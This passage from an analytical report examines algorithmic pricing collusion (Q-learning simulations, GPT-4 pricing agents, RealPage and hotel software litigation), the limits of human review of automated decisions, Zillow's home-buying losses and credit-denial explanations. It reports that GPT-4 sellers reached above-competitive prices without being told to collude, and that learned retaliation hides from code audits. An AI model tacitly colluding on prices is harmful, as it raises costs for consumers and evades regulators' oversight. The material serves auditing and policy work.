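The programs needed at least hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price a day, 500,000 rounds would take nearly 1,400 years. Even at one price a minute, they would take almost a year, and costs and customers would change in that time. A firm could train its program in a simulated market first, but it would have to guess how its rivals' software behaves.

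The basic market is also very simple. Calvano and colleagues found that the result survived differences in cost and demand, more sellers and several kinds of uncertainty, but real sellers offer thousands of products and face new competitors. The two sellers also used the same learning method, and the robustness tests do not show what would happen if a Q-learning program faced a rival whose prices were set by a fixed rule or a human manager. The program would gain little from a high price if its rival always undercut it by 1%.

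Better software can even make high prices harder to sustain. The Third Circuit cites Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2019), who found that a seller with better demand forecasts is more tempted to undercut its rivals when it expects customers to be willing to pay a lot, because that is when undercutting is most profitable.

The objection about training time is weaker for language models, because they are already trained when a seller starts using them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano's. Pairs of GPT-4 sellers reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, without being told to collude. Sellers whose prompt mentioned that a lower price usually sells more units charged less than sellers whose prompt stressed protecting profit. A manager could easily write either prompt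 without thinking about competition law. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models could set higher or lower prices.

### The German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in each station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its price and how quickly it responded to a rival. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available.

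A station might also adopt software because its local market was already changing, which would make the software look responsible for the change. The researchers reduced this problem by predicting each station's adoption from decisions at its brand's head office, which is unlikely to choose software because of conditions at one station.

Adoption raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its wholesale cost, but only for stations with local competitors. An early version of the study, from 2020, gives the results for areas with exactly two stations:

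| Stations that adopted | Change in the area's margins |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | 28% higher |

On a margin of 8 cents a litre, 28% would be a little over 2 cents. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because a station with no local rival should also have benefited if the software had only helped stations predict demand. The increase also appeared only about a year after both stations had adopted it, which would fit programs that learn slowly.

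Assad and colleagues used price data to infer which stations had adopted pricing software, so they could not see how the software worked. Two neighbouring stations might have had separate programs that learned to avoid price wars, or they might have bought from the same vendor. Drivers would pay the same either way, but a lawyer would have a much better chance of proving an agreement if the stations shared a vendor.

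### RealPage and the rent next door

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued it, and in January 2025 they added six large landlords as defendants. They alleged that RealPage had 80% of the US market for this kind of software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*.

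Two of RealPage's products used records that landlords normally keep from one another. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains its settlement with the company, lists these records as rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and whether tenants accepted them, and forecasts of how full each building would be.

Suppose a landlord with ten empty flats wants to charge $2,000 a month. She may cut the rent to $1,900 in case the building next door also has flats to fill. If that building is full, software that holds its records can detect this and recommend that she keep the rent at $2,000. According to the Justice Department, a RealPage executive told one landlord that competitors' data could show when it "may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase for the day".

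The same data can also show that the building next door is emptying and that the landlord should cut her rent sooner. RealPage insists that its data historically pushed rents lower, according to The Real Deal (2025), a property trade publication. The government says the software treated increases and cuts differently. It used competitors' data to calculate a lowest and a highest rent for each type of flat, and its recommendations could go above the highest but never below the lowest.

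Landlords did not have to accept RealPage's recommendations, and how often they did became one of the main disputes. ProPublica reported in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of them, according to former employees. RealPage has said that landlords accept fewer than half for new leases. The rate matters because recommendations can raise rents only if landlords follow them, and a landlord who nearly always does has in effect let the software set the rent.

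An acceptance rate can also understate the software's influence. If two landlords always charge 1% less than RealPage recommends, their acceptance rate is zero, but their rents still rise and fall together. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), US competition agencies have argued that rivals can break Section 1 by sharing a starting price, even if their final prices differ.

The government also alleged that RealPage made its recommendations hard to reject. It said the company pressed landlords to turn on "auto-accept", which put recommended rents into effect without further approval. RealPage's pricing advisers allegedly obstructed landlords' employees who tried to reject a recommendation, and landlords who wanted to use their own advisers had to send them on a certification course lasting several days, according to Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm. With auto-accept on,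 a tenant's rent is a fully automated decision, and the landlord's right to override it has an effect only if someone checks the rent.

The Justice Department also alleged that property managers phoned and emailed competitors to ask about rents and occupancy, and that the landlord Greystar gave a rival its auto-accept settings on request. Because the government had evidence of this direct contact, the RealPage case is a poor test of whether the law can apply to the use of software alone.

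### What the settlements changed

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

| Part of the software | What the settlement requires |
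|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Use only the landlord's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Use private data only if it is at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| Local detail | Build no new models from private data that distinguish areas smaller than the whole country |
| Limits on rent changes | Allow the same percentage below the lowest rent as above the highest, with the landlord choosing the percentage |
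| Auto-accept | Let each landlord choose its own settings |
| Rejecting advice | Do nothing to impede it, and offer no reward for accepting |

RealPage's software can still be trained on thousands of old leases, and can learn from them that tenants renew less often after a large increase. But it can no longer use this week's vacancies next door when it recommends a landlord's rent. As an exception, if a new building has too little history, the software can use records from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area.

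These rules do not stop software from tracking the rents that competitors advertise and learning to match them. The settlement covers shared private data, so two landlords using separate programs could still keep rents high without an agreement, as the sellers did in Calvano's simulation.

The landlords have settled separately. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 homes, agreed to stop using software that bases recommendations on private data, and a judge approved that deal in March 2026, according to Courthouse News. Greystar and another landlord, LivCor, each agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and a judge entered LivCor's deal in June (MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026)). Landlords have also settled renters' own claims for $218 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Landlords Settle Rent-Fixing Claims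 for $218M*. Each renter may receive little of that money. If a hypothetical one million renters shared it equally, each would get $218 before lawyers' fees.

### Two appeals courts and the same hotel software

Because RealPage settled, the Justice Department's case against it never produced a ruling on whether the software was illegal. The closest guidance from appeals courts comes from two lawsuits over pricing software now owned by Cendyn, one brought by hotel guests in Las Vegas and the other by hotel guests in Atlantic City. The casino company Caesars was a defendant in both.

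In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled against the Las Vegas hotel guests. It held that competing hotels do not restrain trade merely by each buying the same software, even if prices then rise. The court gave the example of a market research firm hired by several competing hotels. Each hotel learns the same things about its customers, but it has as much reason to compete as before. A rule against sharing a supplier could also hurt competition, since a hotel might have to settle for worse advice if a competitor had already hired the best firm. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

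The guests in Atlantic City won the right to continue in July 2026. Theirs was the first such claim that a federal appeals court had allowed past a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). The two groups had made different allegations:

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software use one hotel's private data to advise another? | The guests did not allege it | The guests alleged it |
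| Did the hotels agree with one another? | The guests dropped this claim on appeal | The guests alleged it |
| How often did hotels accept the advice? | 90% of the time, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90% of the time |
| Result | Dismissed | Goes ahead |

The acceptance rate was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the different results. Holland & Knight (2026) describes an emerging consensus that a claim can survive only if the guests allege that competitors pooled private data. The Ninth Circuit noted that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information.

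The courts seem to disagree about what a rise in prices shows. Atlantic City hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them, which would raise room revenue by about 19%. The Third Circuit found this suspicious because casinos earn most of their money from gambling and normally want full hotels, so a hotel that kept its rates high while rooms stood empty was acting against its own interest unless it knew its rivals would do the same. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation".

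There are other explanations. Travel changed a great deal between 2019 and 2022, and each hotel may have learned from its software that it had been charging too little. The guests in Las Vegas also complained that Cendyn had shifted hotels from filling rooms to charging more for them, and the Ninth Circuit replied that a firm does nothing wrong by maximising profit. The Third Circuit's inference is stronger if the hotels knew they were pooling their data, because each then had reason to expect the others to hold their prices too.

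Neither court decided how Cendyn's software works, because judges at this stage assume that the allegations are true. The guests in Atlantic City must now prove theirs. The trial judge had dismissed their case partly because they had not explained in enough detail how the software exchanged information. The Third Circuit said that outsiders cannot describe secret software before they have a right to inspect it. This may be the most useful part of the decision for people harmed by other automated systems, who face the same problem.

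The court also borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested replacing the algorithm with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, software probably isn't either. The test works well for a shared vendor, but it doesn't help with programs that learn separately, because no intermediary collects the competitors' plans or tells them what to charge.

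### State laws on shared software

Some states have passed laws without waiting for the courts. In 2026 New Jersey passed the Forbidding the Algorithmic Inflation of Rent (FAIR) Act. It bars landlords and property managers from using certain outside software to set rents, lease terms or occupancy levels based on shared, competitively sensitive information, according to Mondaq. A tenant's lawyer can focus on what information the software used instead of proving what the landlords intended.

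New York's law on rent software, in force since December 2025, goes further because it can also cover software that coordinates rents using public data. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It covers pricing tools that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data, and it forbids anyone to coerce a firm into adopting a price that such a tool recommends. The law also makes it easier for a lawsuit to survive a motion to dismiss. Cities including Philadelphia and San Francisco have restricted rent-setting software.

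A ban that covers public data is harder for software companies to evade, but it can also prohibit harmless tools, such as one that tells a small landlord what similar flats cost. New Jersey's narrower rule avoids that problem but still lets landlords use software that tracks advertised rents. None of these laws clearly applies to two sellers whose separately built programs have learned not to undercut each other.

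### What would an auditor need to examine?

The most useful evidence about a shared vendor's software is the data it uses. An auditor could give the software a landlord's real records, change only the private occupancy figures of the building next door, and see whether the recommended rent changes. If it does, the software is using a competitor's private data, even if the vendor denies it. RealPage must let the government inspect its code and a plain-language outline of it, and must explain on request how it trains its models and sets prices. The government also chooses the monitor who checks compliance, although RealPage pays. This arrangement is more independent than the one for Meta's housing advertisements, where Meta proposed the reviewer. But Meta had to meet numerical targets for its results, while RealPage has no target for rents.

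Code reveals much less about programs that learn separately. The Q-learning formula contains no instruction to retaliate. The retaliation is in the 3,375 numbers that the program learned, so an auditor who read only the code would find an ordinary profit-maximising program. The objective reveals little more, because every seller wants to maximise profit. The weight on future profit, δ, is a better clue. A program that gives future profit no weight gains nothing by forgoing the extra 75 from undercutting, so a very short horizon makes deliberate restraint unlikely. A long horizon does not prove such restraint, however, since a sensible firm also cares about next year's customers.

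The auditor could instead repeat Calvano's test on copies of the real programs, forcing one to cut its price in a simulated market and watching how the other responds. The test requires both sellers' software. A firm checking its own program could hardly ask its main competitor for a copy without raising suspicion of collusion, so in practice a regulator would have to demand both programs.

With records from only one seller, an auditor can estimate whether that seller kept passing up profitable price cuts. In the simulated market, a seller that stays at 1.92 gives up 75 in profit in every round in which its rival would have been slow to respond. But a human manager who fears a price war legally passes up the same cuts. An auditor could therefore prove that two programs keep prices 30% above the competitive level and still have no evidence of an agreement that a court could punish.

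## Would human review catch the errors, and what else can?

Many laws and company policies respond to worries about automated decisions by having a person review them. No bank could review every card payment this way, but a lender could have an employee review each mortgage refusal, and an advertising platform could do the same for each ban. Review would help only if the reviewers can tell the software's wrong decisions from its right ones.

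### What oversight policies take for granted

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and official guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The rest call for officials to keep their discretion or to exercise "meaningful" oversight.

Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. They often defer to software even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When people overrule software, they often pick the wrong cases. In several parts of the US, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

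Green also objects that promising human oversight makes a bad algorithm easier to adopt. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who checks the results, and blame that official when something goes wrong. He would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm. He thinks an agency should improve or drop any algorithm that needs frequent overrides to be safe.

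His evidence comes largely from courts, policing and laboratory experiments, so it may not apply to banks, which lose money when their reviewers make mistakes. It also includes an exception, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening algorithm's errors.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reached similar conclusions. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes twelve assumptions that often turn out to be wrong:

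| Assumption | What can happen instead |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | Unusual conditions cause errors |
| It will pass unusual cases to a person | It has no mechanism for doing so |
| Automation does not affect a reviewer's judgement | The reviewer defers to the suggestion |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The person only confirms the result |
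| Reviewers have the authority to disagree | They fear the consequences if the system proves right |
| People and machines do better together | They combine the weaknesses of both |
| Reviewers have the tools to step in | Their screens show the problem late or unclearly |
| Explanations improve oversight | A simple explanation makes a wrong result more convincing |
| Review makes up for a poor system | The organisation tests the system less |
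| Reviewers know what to do | Nobody has told them when to intervene |
| Reviewers are able to do it | They are distracted or have too little time to react |
| Reviewers have the right intentions | They follow their employer's targets |

Several problems weakened human review in Poland, where employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes.

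### Experiments with bankers and doctors

The experiment closest to lending comes from Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. Half worked in banking and chose whom to lend to, and half worked in human resources and chose whom to hire.

The loan applicants were 528 volunteers who had played a game in which each received a loan of 100 units, worth about €4.30. The loan grew to 300 units, and each volunteer chose how much to repay. On average they repaid 108. The researchers trained one model to predict repayment from facts that included gender and nationality, and a "fair" model that left those two out. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair, with advice from one of the models or with none. The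 bankers' pay depended on how much a chosen applicant had repaid.

Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. But even when the model rated the recommended applicant two grades higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than by chance. As a result, the groups with advice earned no more than the group without it.

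Participants also followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had warned them about it. Without advice, they favoured women. That preference disappeared when they were advised by the fair model, and they discriminated against women when advised by the discriminatory model, which favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias based on nationality. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

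This experiment is a harsh test of human review because the bankers saw only the information given to the model. A real loan officer could phone the applicant or ask for a payslip.

Doctors in two studies cited by the EDPS trusted the software too much. When 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, they were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations did the most damage when they came with a brief, easily understood explanation.

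### How good does a reviewer have to be?

A short calculation shows why both too much trust and too little can make review useless. Let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong. Suppose a reviewer reverses a share a of the wrong decisions and a share b of the right ones. Review then removes e × a errors and creates (1 − e) × b new ones, so it reduces the total only if

a / b > (1 − e) / e

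| Share of decisions that are wrong | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to reverse a wrong decision than a right one |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 499 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 2.3 |

A reviewer who reverses 60% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones would correct 30 errors and create 95 among 1,000 cases with an error rate of 5%. Among 1,000 difficult cases with an error rate of 30%, the same reviewer would correct 180 errors and create 70. This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful. If a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful approval, a reviewer who only reverses refusals can be worth having even if they create more errors than they correct.

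A reviewer who has information that the model lacks is more likely to beat the required ratio. In consumer lending, analysts who review unclear cases can consider a temporary drop in income during parental leave, or property that could secure the loan, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. The reviewer also needs enough time to use that information and the authority to act on it without fear of punishment.

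Reviewers also need feedback to learn which of their overrides were mistakes. Participants in the hiring and lending experiment complained that they never found out. A loan officer who approves someone the model refused will eventually see whether that person repays, but one who refuses someone the model approved will usually not learn whether that person would have repaid.

Recruiters had some of these advantages in a study described by NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen. Recruiters working alone produced lists of candidates that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and longer deliberation made their lists fairer still. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves. These recruiters could add people the software had left out, which a reviewer with only an approve button cannot do.

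### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Review works best where errors are common, so a firm can reserve it for cases near the threshold or with poor data. Orchard, a US company that lends against the value of customers' old homes, worked roughly this way. According to The Real Deal (2021), its software did about 70% of the valuation work, and people did the rest or stepped in when there were too few comparable homes.

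The weakness of this approach is that the software selects which cases a person sees. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, makes this point about social networks, where moderators judge only posts that the software has flagged. A thief's application with a complete set of stolen documents may get a very low fraud score, so it would never reach an employee who reviews only borderline cases. To find such errors, a firm has to check some cases regardless of their score.

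### How many cases must a firm sample?

If a share q of decisions is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − q, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − q)^n. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

With an error rate of 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 cases has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. For the same chance at other low error rates, the sample size has to be about 3 divided by the error rate.

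| Error rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of including an error | Customers to sample if the cases must come from a group that makes up 2% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1.5 million |

One reviewer checking 200 cases a day would need 15 working days for 3,000 cases and 750 days for 150,000. A firm that knows who belongs to the smaller group can avoid most of this work by sampling 3,000 cases directly from that group. Lenders often lack that information, and some platforms would have to guess a user's race.

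A reviewer who finds one error also learns little about how common errors are. If the reviewer finds exactly one error in 3,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from roughly 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540. A firm needs a far larger sample to tell whether one group has twice as many errors as another.

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every error. If reviewers spot only half, the chance of finding at least one error in a sample of 3,000 cases falls from 95% to 78%, and the firm needs to review about 6,000 cases to get back to 95%. Airports measure how often their X-ray screeners miss weapons by inserting images of fictional ones at unpredictable moments, and they tell the screeners whether they caught them. A lender could test its reviewers in the same way by mixing in old applications whose outcomes it already knows.

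Even a perfect reviewer cannot identify an error if nobody can know the right answer. A lender cannot learn whether refused applicants would have repaid unless it approves some of them at random. A reviewer can recognise a fraudulent advertisement, but cannot tell whether an advertisement should have been shown to someone else. Reviewing a sample of prices can reveal any that broke the seller's own rules, but not whether the software raised them.

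The EDPS adds that sampling finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and using the results to change the system. Correcting only the sampled cases would leave the cause of the errors in place.

### Alarms and comparison groups

A firm can also look for errors by monitoring totals. Suppose a bank normally declines 4% of 100,000 payments an hour, or 4,000. If payments were independent, the standard deviation would be about 62, and an alarm set at three standard deviations would sound when declines rose above 4,186 or fell below 3,814. The real number of declines varies more, for example between a weekday morning and a Saturday night, so the bank would set wider limits based on similar hours in the past.

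Alarms on a total can miss harm to a small group. If 2% of those payments come from one group and its refusal rate doubles to 8%, the bank refuses 80 more payments, for a total of 4,080, which is well inside the limits. A separate count for the group would show 160 refusals instead of the usual 80, an increase of about nine standard deviations.

But more alarms mean more false ones. An alarm set at three standard deviations and checked hourly goes off by chance about 0.27% of the time, or 24 times a year. A bank with 200 such alarms would get 13 false ones a day, and its staff might stop taking alarms seriously.

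Alarms on the data going into a model usually go off sooner than alarms on outcomes. If a credit bureau changes its format and the share of applications with no recorded income jumps from 2% to 30%, a lender can notice within hours, while the resulting bad loans might take a year to default.

An alarm seldom identifies the cause of a problem, but a comparison group can help find it. A bank that introduces a new fraud model could leave a random 5% of customers on the old one. If refusals rise equally in both groups, the likely cause is a change in the payments themselves, such as a wave of fraud. If they rise only under the new model, the model is the cause. The bank still has to find out whether the extra refusals were mistakes, and if the old model is worse, the customers left on it are exposed to more errors during the test.

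### Limits, staged release and shut-off

Some controls reduce the damage from an error even if nobody notices it. A price cap would have stopped the two Amazon booksellers' pricing rules from raising a book's price to $23 million, and a lender can limit how much it lends each day through a new model. These limits must be tight, since a cap at ten times the normal price still allows large overcharges.

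Staged release works in a similar way. Suppose a firm that makes 50 million decisions a day installs an update with a 2% error rate. The update would cause a million errors on the first day if it applied to every decision, but 10,000 if the firm started with 1% of them, which is still plenty to reveal the fault. This works for fraud models because customers complain quickly. A small trial reveals much less about loan defaults, which take years to appear, or about pricing software that starts a price war only when many sellers use it.

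Software can also shut a system off when an alarm sounds, but something else then has to make the decisions. A bank can't stop approving payments for all its customers, so it needs an older model or a few simple rules to switch to. Shutting the system off doesn't undo its past errors. A shop can refund an overcharge and a bank can approve a second attempt at a payment, but a jobseeker can't apply for a vacancy that has closed.

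### Zillow's home-buying business

The US property website Zillow began buying homes in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. It made owners cash offers, renovated the homes it bought and resold them. To set an offer, it had to estimate what a home was worth and what it would sell for months later.

Much of the public detail about how Zillow did this comes from a lawsuit by its investors, who say it misled them. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) summarises their allegations, which they have not yet had to prove. Zillow's valuation model, the Zestimate, estimated a home's current value, and a pricing expert adjusted the figure. Other models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021 Zillow began making initial offers in some markets based on the Zestimate, without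 a pricing expert's adjustment.

Zillow wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month by 2024. According to former employees cited in the investors' lawsuit, its models underestimated how fast prices were rising in early 2021, and it missed its buying targets. The investors allege that between about June and August, Zillow then raised its offers across all markets to an average of 4–8% above what its algorithm and analysts recommended. A later order, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), describes purchasing managers adding up to 7%, after which purchases more than doubled in one quarter.

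Zillow's finance chief, Allen Parker, confirmed the push to buy more homes. "We made a decision that we needed to increase our acquisition pace," he told analysts in November 2021, according to The Real Deal. He did not confirm the size of the alleged increases in that statement.

Those increases would have been large compared with Zillow's margins. Its chief operating officer said the company aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on each home, or $8,000 on a $400,000 home. In the second quarter of 2021 it made 5.76%, largely because prices had risen. The table shows the profit on a hypothetical home on which Zillow would break even at $400,000 if its forecast were right.

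| Resale value after costs | Profit with an offer of $400,000 | Profit with an offer 6% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 6% above forecast | $24,000 | $0 |
| As forecast | $0 | −$24,000 |
| 3% below forecast | −$12,000 | −$36,000 |

While home prices rose faster than forecast, Zillow could overpay by 6% and still break even. Once prices stopped rising faster than forecast, it lost money on the higher offers.

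Sellers' choices made forecast errors more expensive. Suppose two homes are each worth $400,000, and the model values one at $380,000 and the other at $420,000. The errors average zero, but only the second owner is likely to accept an offer at the model's estimate, so the company buys the home it has overvalued. This is the winner's curse, which firms bidding in advertising auctions also face. A company that must meet a volume target can't easily protect itself by bidding less.

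In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers, its home-buying business, and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, because it had paid more that quarter than it now expected to get back. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the quarter and $881 million in all of 2021, according to the Zillow Group results.

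Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the failure of its home-buying business on the unpredictability of house prices. Fortune (2022) reported that the algorithm struggled once the market overheated, and that analysts thought the company had believed its own inflated numbers. According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, Zillow also said that the business could be consistently profitable only at a scale that needed too much capital. Kahn (2021) reported in *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* that Bank of America's analysts examined more than 300 homes Zillow had listed for sale and concluded that it had vastly overpaid in some cities.

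These explanations and the investors' claim could both be true, since managers can make offers worse even when the forecast is already poor. If the investors are right, people at Zillow had the authority to overrule its software and used that authority to pursue the buying target. A judge has set the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

Unlike a lender, which doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, Zillow could check its forecast for each home it bought against the resale price. But resales came months after the purchases, and a shortage of renovation capacity delayed them further. A limit on unsold homes would have capped the loss in the meantime, whatever the cause of the error. Zillow's inventory grew by 6,648 homes in the third quarter alone.

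Zillow stopped making new purchases in October, but it could not return the homes it had already bought or freely back out of contracts for others. When it announced the closure, it expected to lose another $240–265 million, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

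## What can an affected person find out, contest and recover?

A refused loan applicant can sometimes spot an error that all of the lender's own checks would miss. She may know that she repaid a debt her credit file shows as unpaid, or that the lender has confused her with someone with the same name. The law gives people more help to challenge such errors after a refused loan than after most other automated decisions.

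### The letter after a refused loan

A US lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives specific reasons or says the applicant can ask for them, according to *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook.

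The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this rule, requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe the factors it scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must name it, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB doesn't require a specific number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

Under the commentary, a lender also can't cite an incomplete application as its reason for refusing a loan if it had enough data to decide. If it automatically refuses anyone who has been bankrupt, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason. If the score is borderline and an employee then refuses the loan, the lender must give reasons from both the score and the employee's review.

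The notice can still be very short. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant's was too short, how many years would have been enough or how much it lowered her score.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose that it relied on a credit report and to give the credit score it used. The lender must also list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries. It can't give these factors in place of its own reasons, because a credit bureau's score and a lender's model may weigh different things. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the two laws serve different purposes. The credit-report notice points the applicant to her credit file, where she can dispute a mistake. Neither law gives her a right to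 have a person reconsider the refusal.

### How the same refusal can have different reasons

To pick the main reasons for a denial, a lender must compare the applicant with other applicants. The CFPB accepts a comparison either with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or with all applicants. Suppose a lender adds up points for four features and requires 200 to pass, and an applicant scores 180.

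| Feature | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 50 | 54 | 4 | 75 | 25 |
| Share of card limit used | 30 | 42 | 12 | 44 | 14 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 42 | 2 | 60 | 20 |
| Recent applications for credit | 60 | 67 | 7 | 68 | 8 |
| Total | 180 | 205 | 25 | 247 | 67 |

Suppose the lender gives two reasons. If it compares her with people who barely passed, its letter lists her card use and recent applications. If it compares her with all applicants, the letter lists her payment record and the length of her credit history. The two letters share no reasons, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same. The lender could defend either letter, since the CFPB accepts both methods.

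The lists differ because people who barely pass also tend to have blemished records and short histories, so these features don't set her apart from them. Comparing her with people who just passed is probably more useful if she wants to qualify next time. Comparing her with all applicants is better for finding a mistake in her file, because a loss of 25 points on her payment record would prompt her to check whether a payment was wrongly recorded as missed. This lender could list all four features, but a lender whose model has 200 has to choose which ones to list.

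### Reasons from a complex model

Reasons are harder to pick with boosted trees, where the effect of one feature can depend on another. Suppose a model gives these probabilities of default:

| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 5% | 7% |
| Missed payment | 8% | 20% |

An applicant with a missed payment and a short history has a risk of 20%, 15 percentage points above the baseline of 5%. The missed payment accounts for 3 of those points if the lender adds it to the calculation first, and 13 if the lender adds the short history first. The short history accounts for the rest.

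A common solution is the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, which averages a feature's contribution over every possible order:

missed payment: (3 + 13) / 2 = 8

short history: (12 + 2) / 2 = 7

The contributions add up to the full 15 points, and the lender can list the missed payment first. Four features can be ordered in 24 ways, but 20 can be ordered in more than two quintillion, so software estimates the average or uses shortcuts that suit tree models. The method still needs a baseline applicant, and changing the baseline can change the reasons, as it did in the points system.

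Overlapping features can also hide the main reason for a decision. Suppose three similar measures of debt each add 4 points to an applicant's risk, while a recent change of address adds 5. A list that ranks each feature separately would put the address change first, although debt added 12 points in total. A lender can avoid this by grouping related features before ranking them, but it then has to decide which ones belong together.

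### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Customer service staff could not explain the difference, and many people concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women.

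New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the Apple Card, and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. The department examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state and found no unlawful discrimination. Men and women with similar credit records generally got similar results. Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records, for example if one has mostly used cards in the other's name.

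The department nevertheless criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. Better explanations might have settled many of the complaints, but no single customer could have used one to rule out discrimination.

Under Regulation B, a lender has generally not taken adverse action if the customer accepts the credit it offers, so someone who accepts a card with a lower limit than they wanted may never receive a statement of reasons.

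### When is a credit score a decision in Europe?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies in any sector. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

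A firm can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, state her case and contest the decision. An online lender will often rely on the contract exception, but it may have to show that automation is necessary, not just cheaper.

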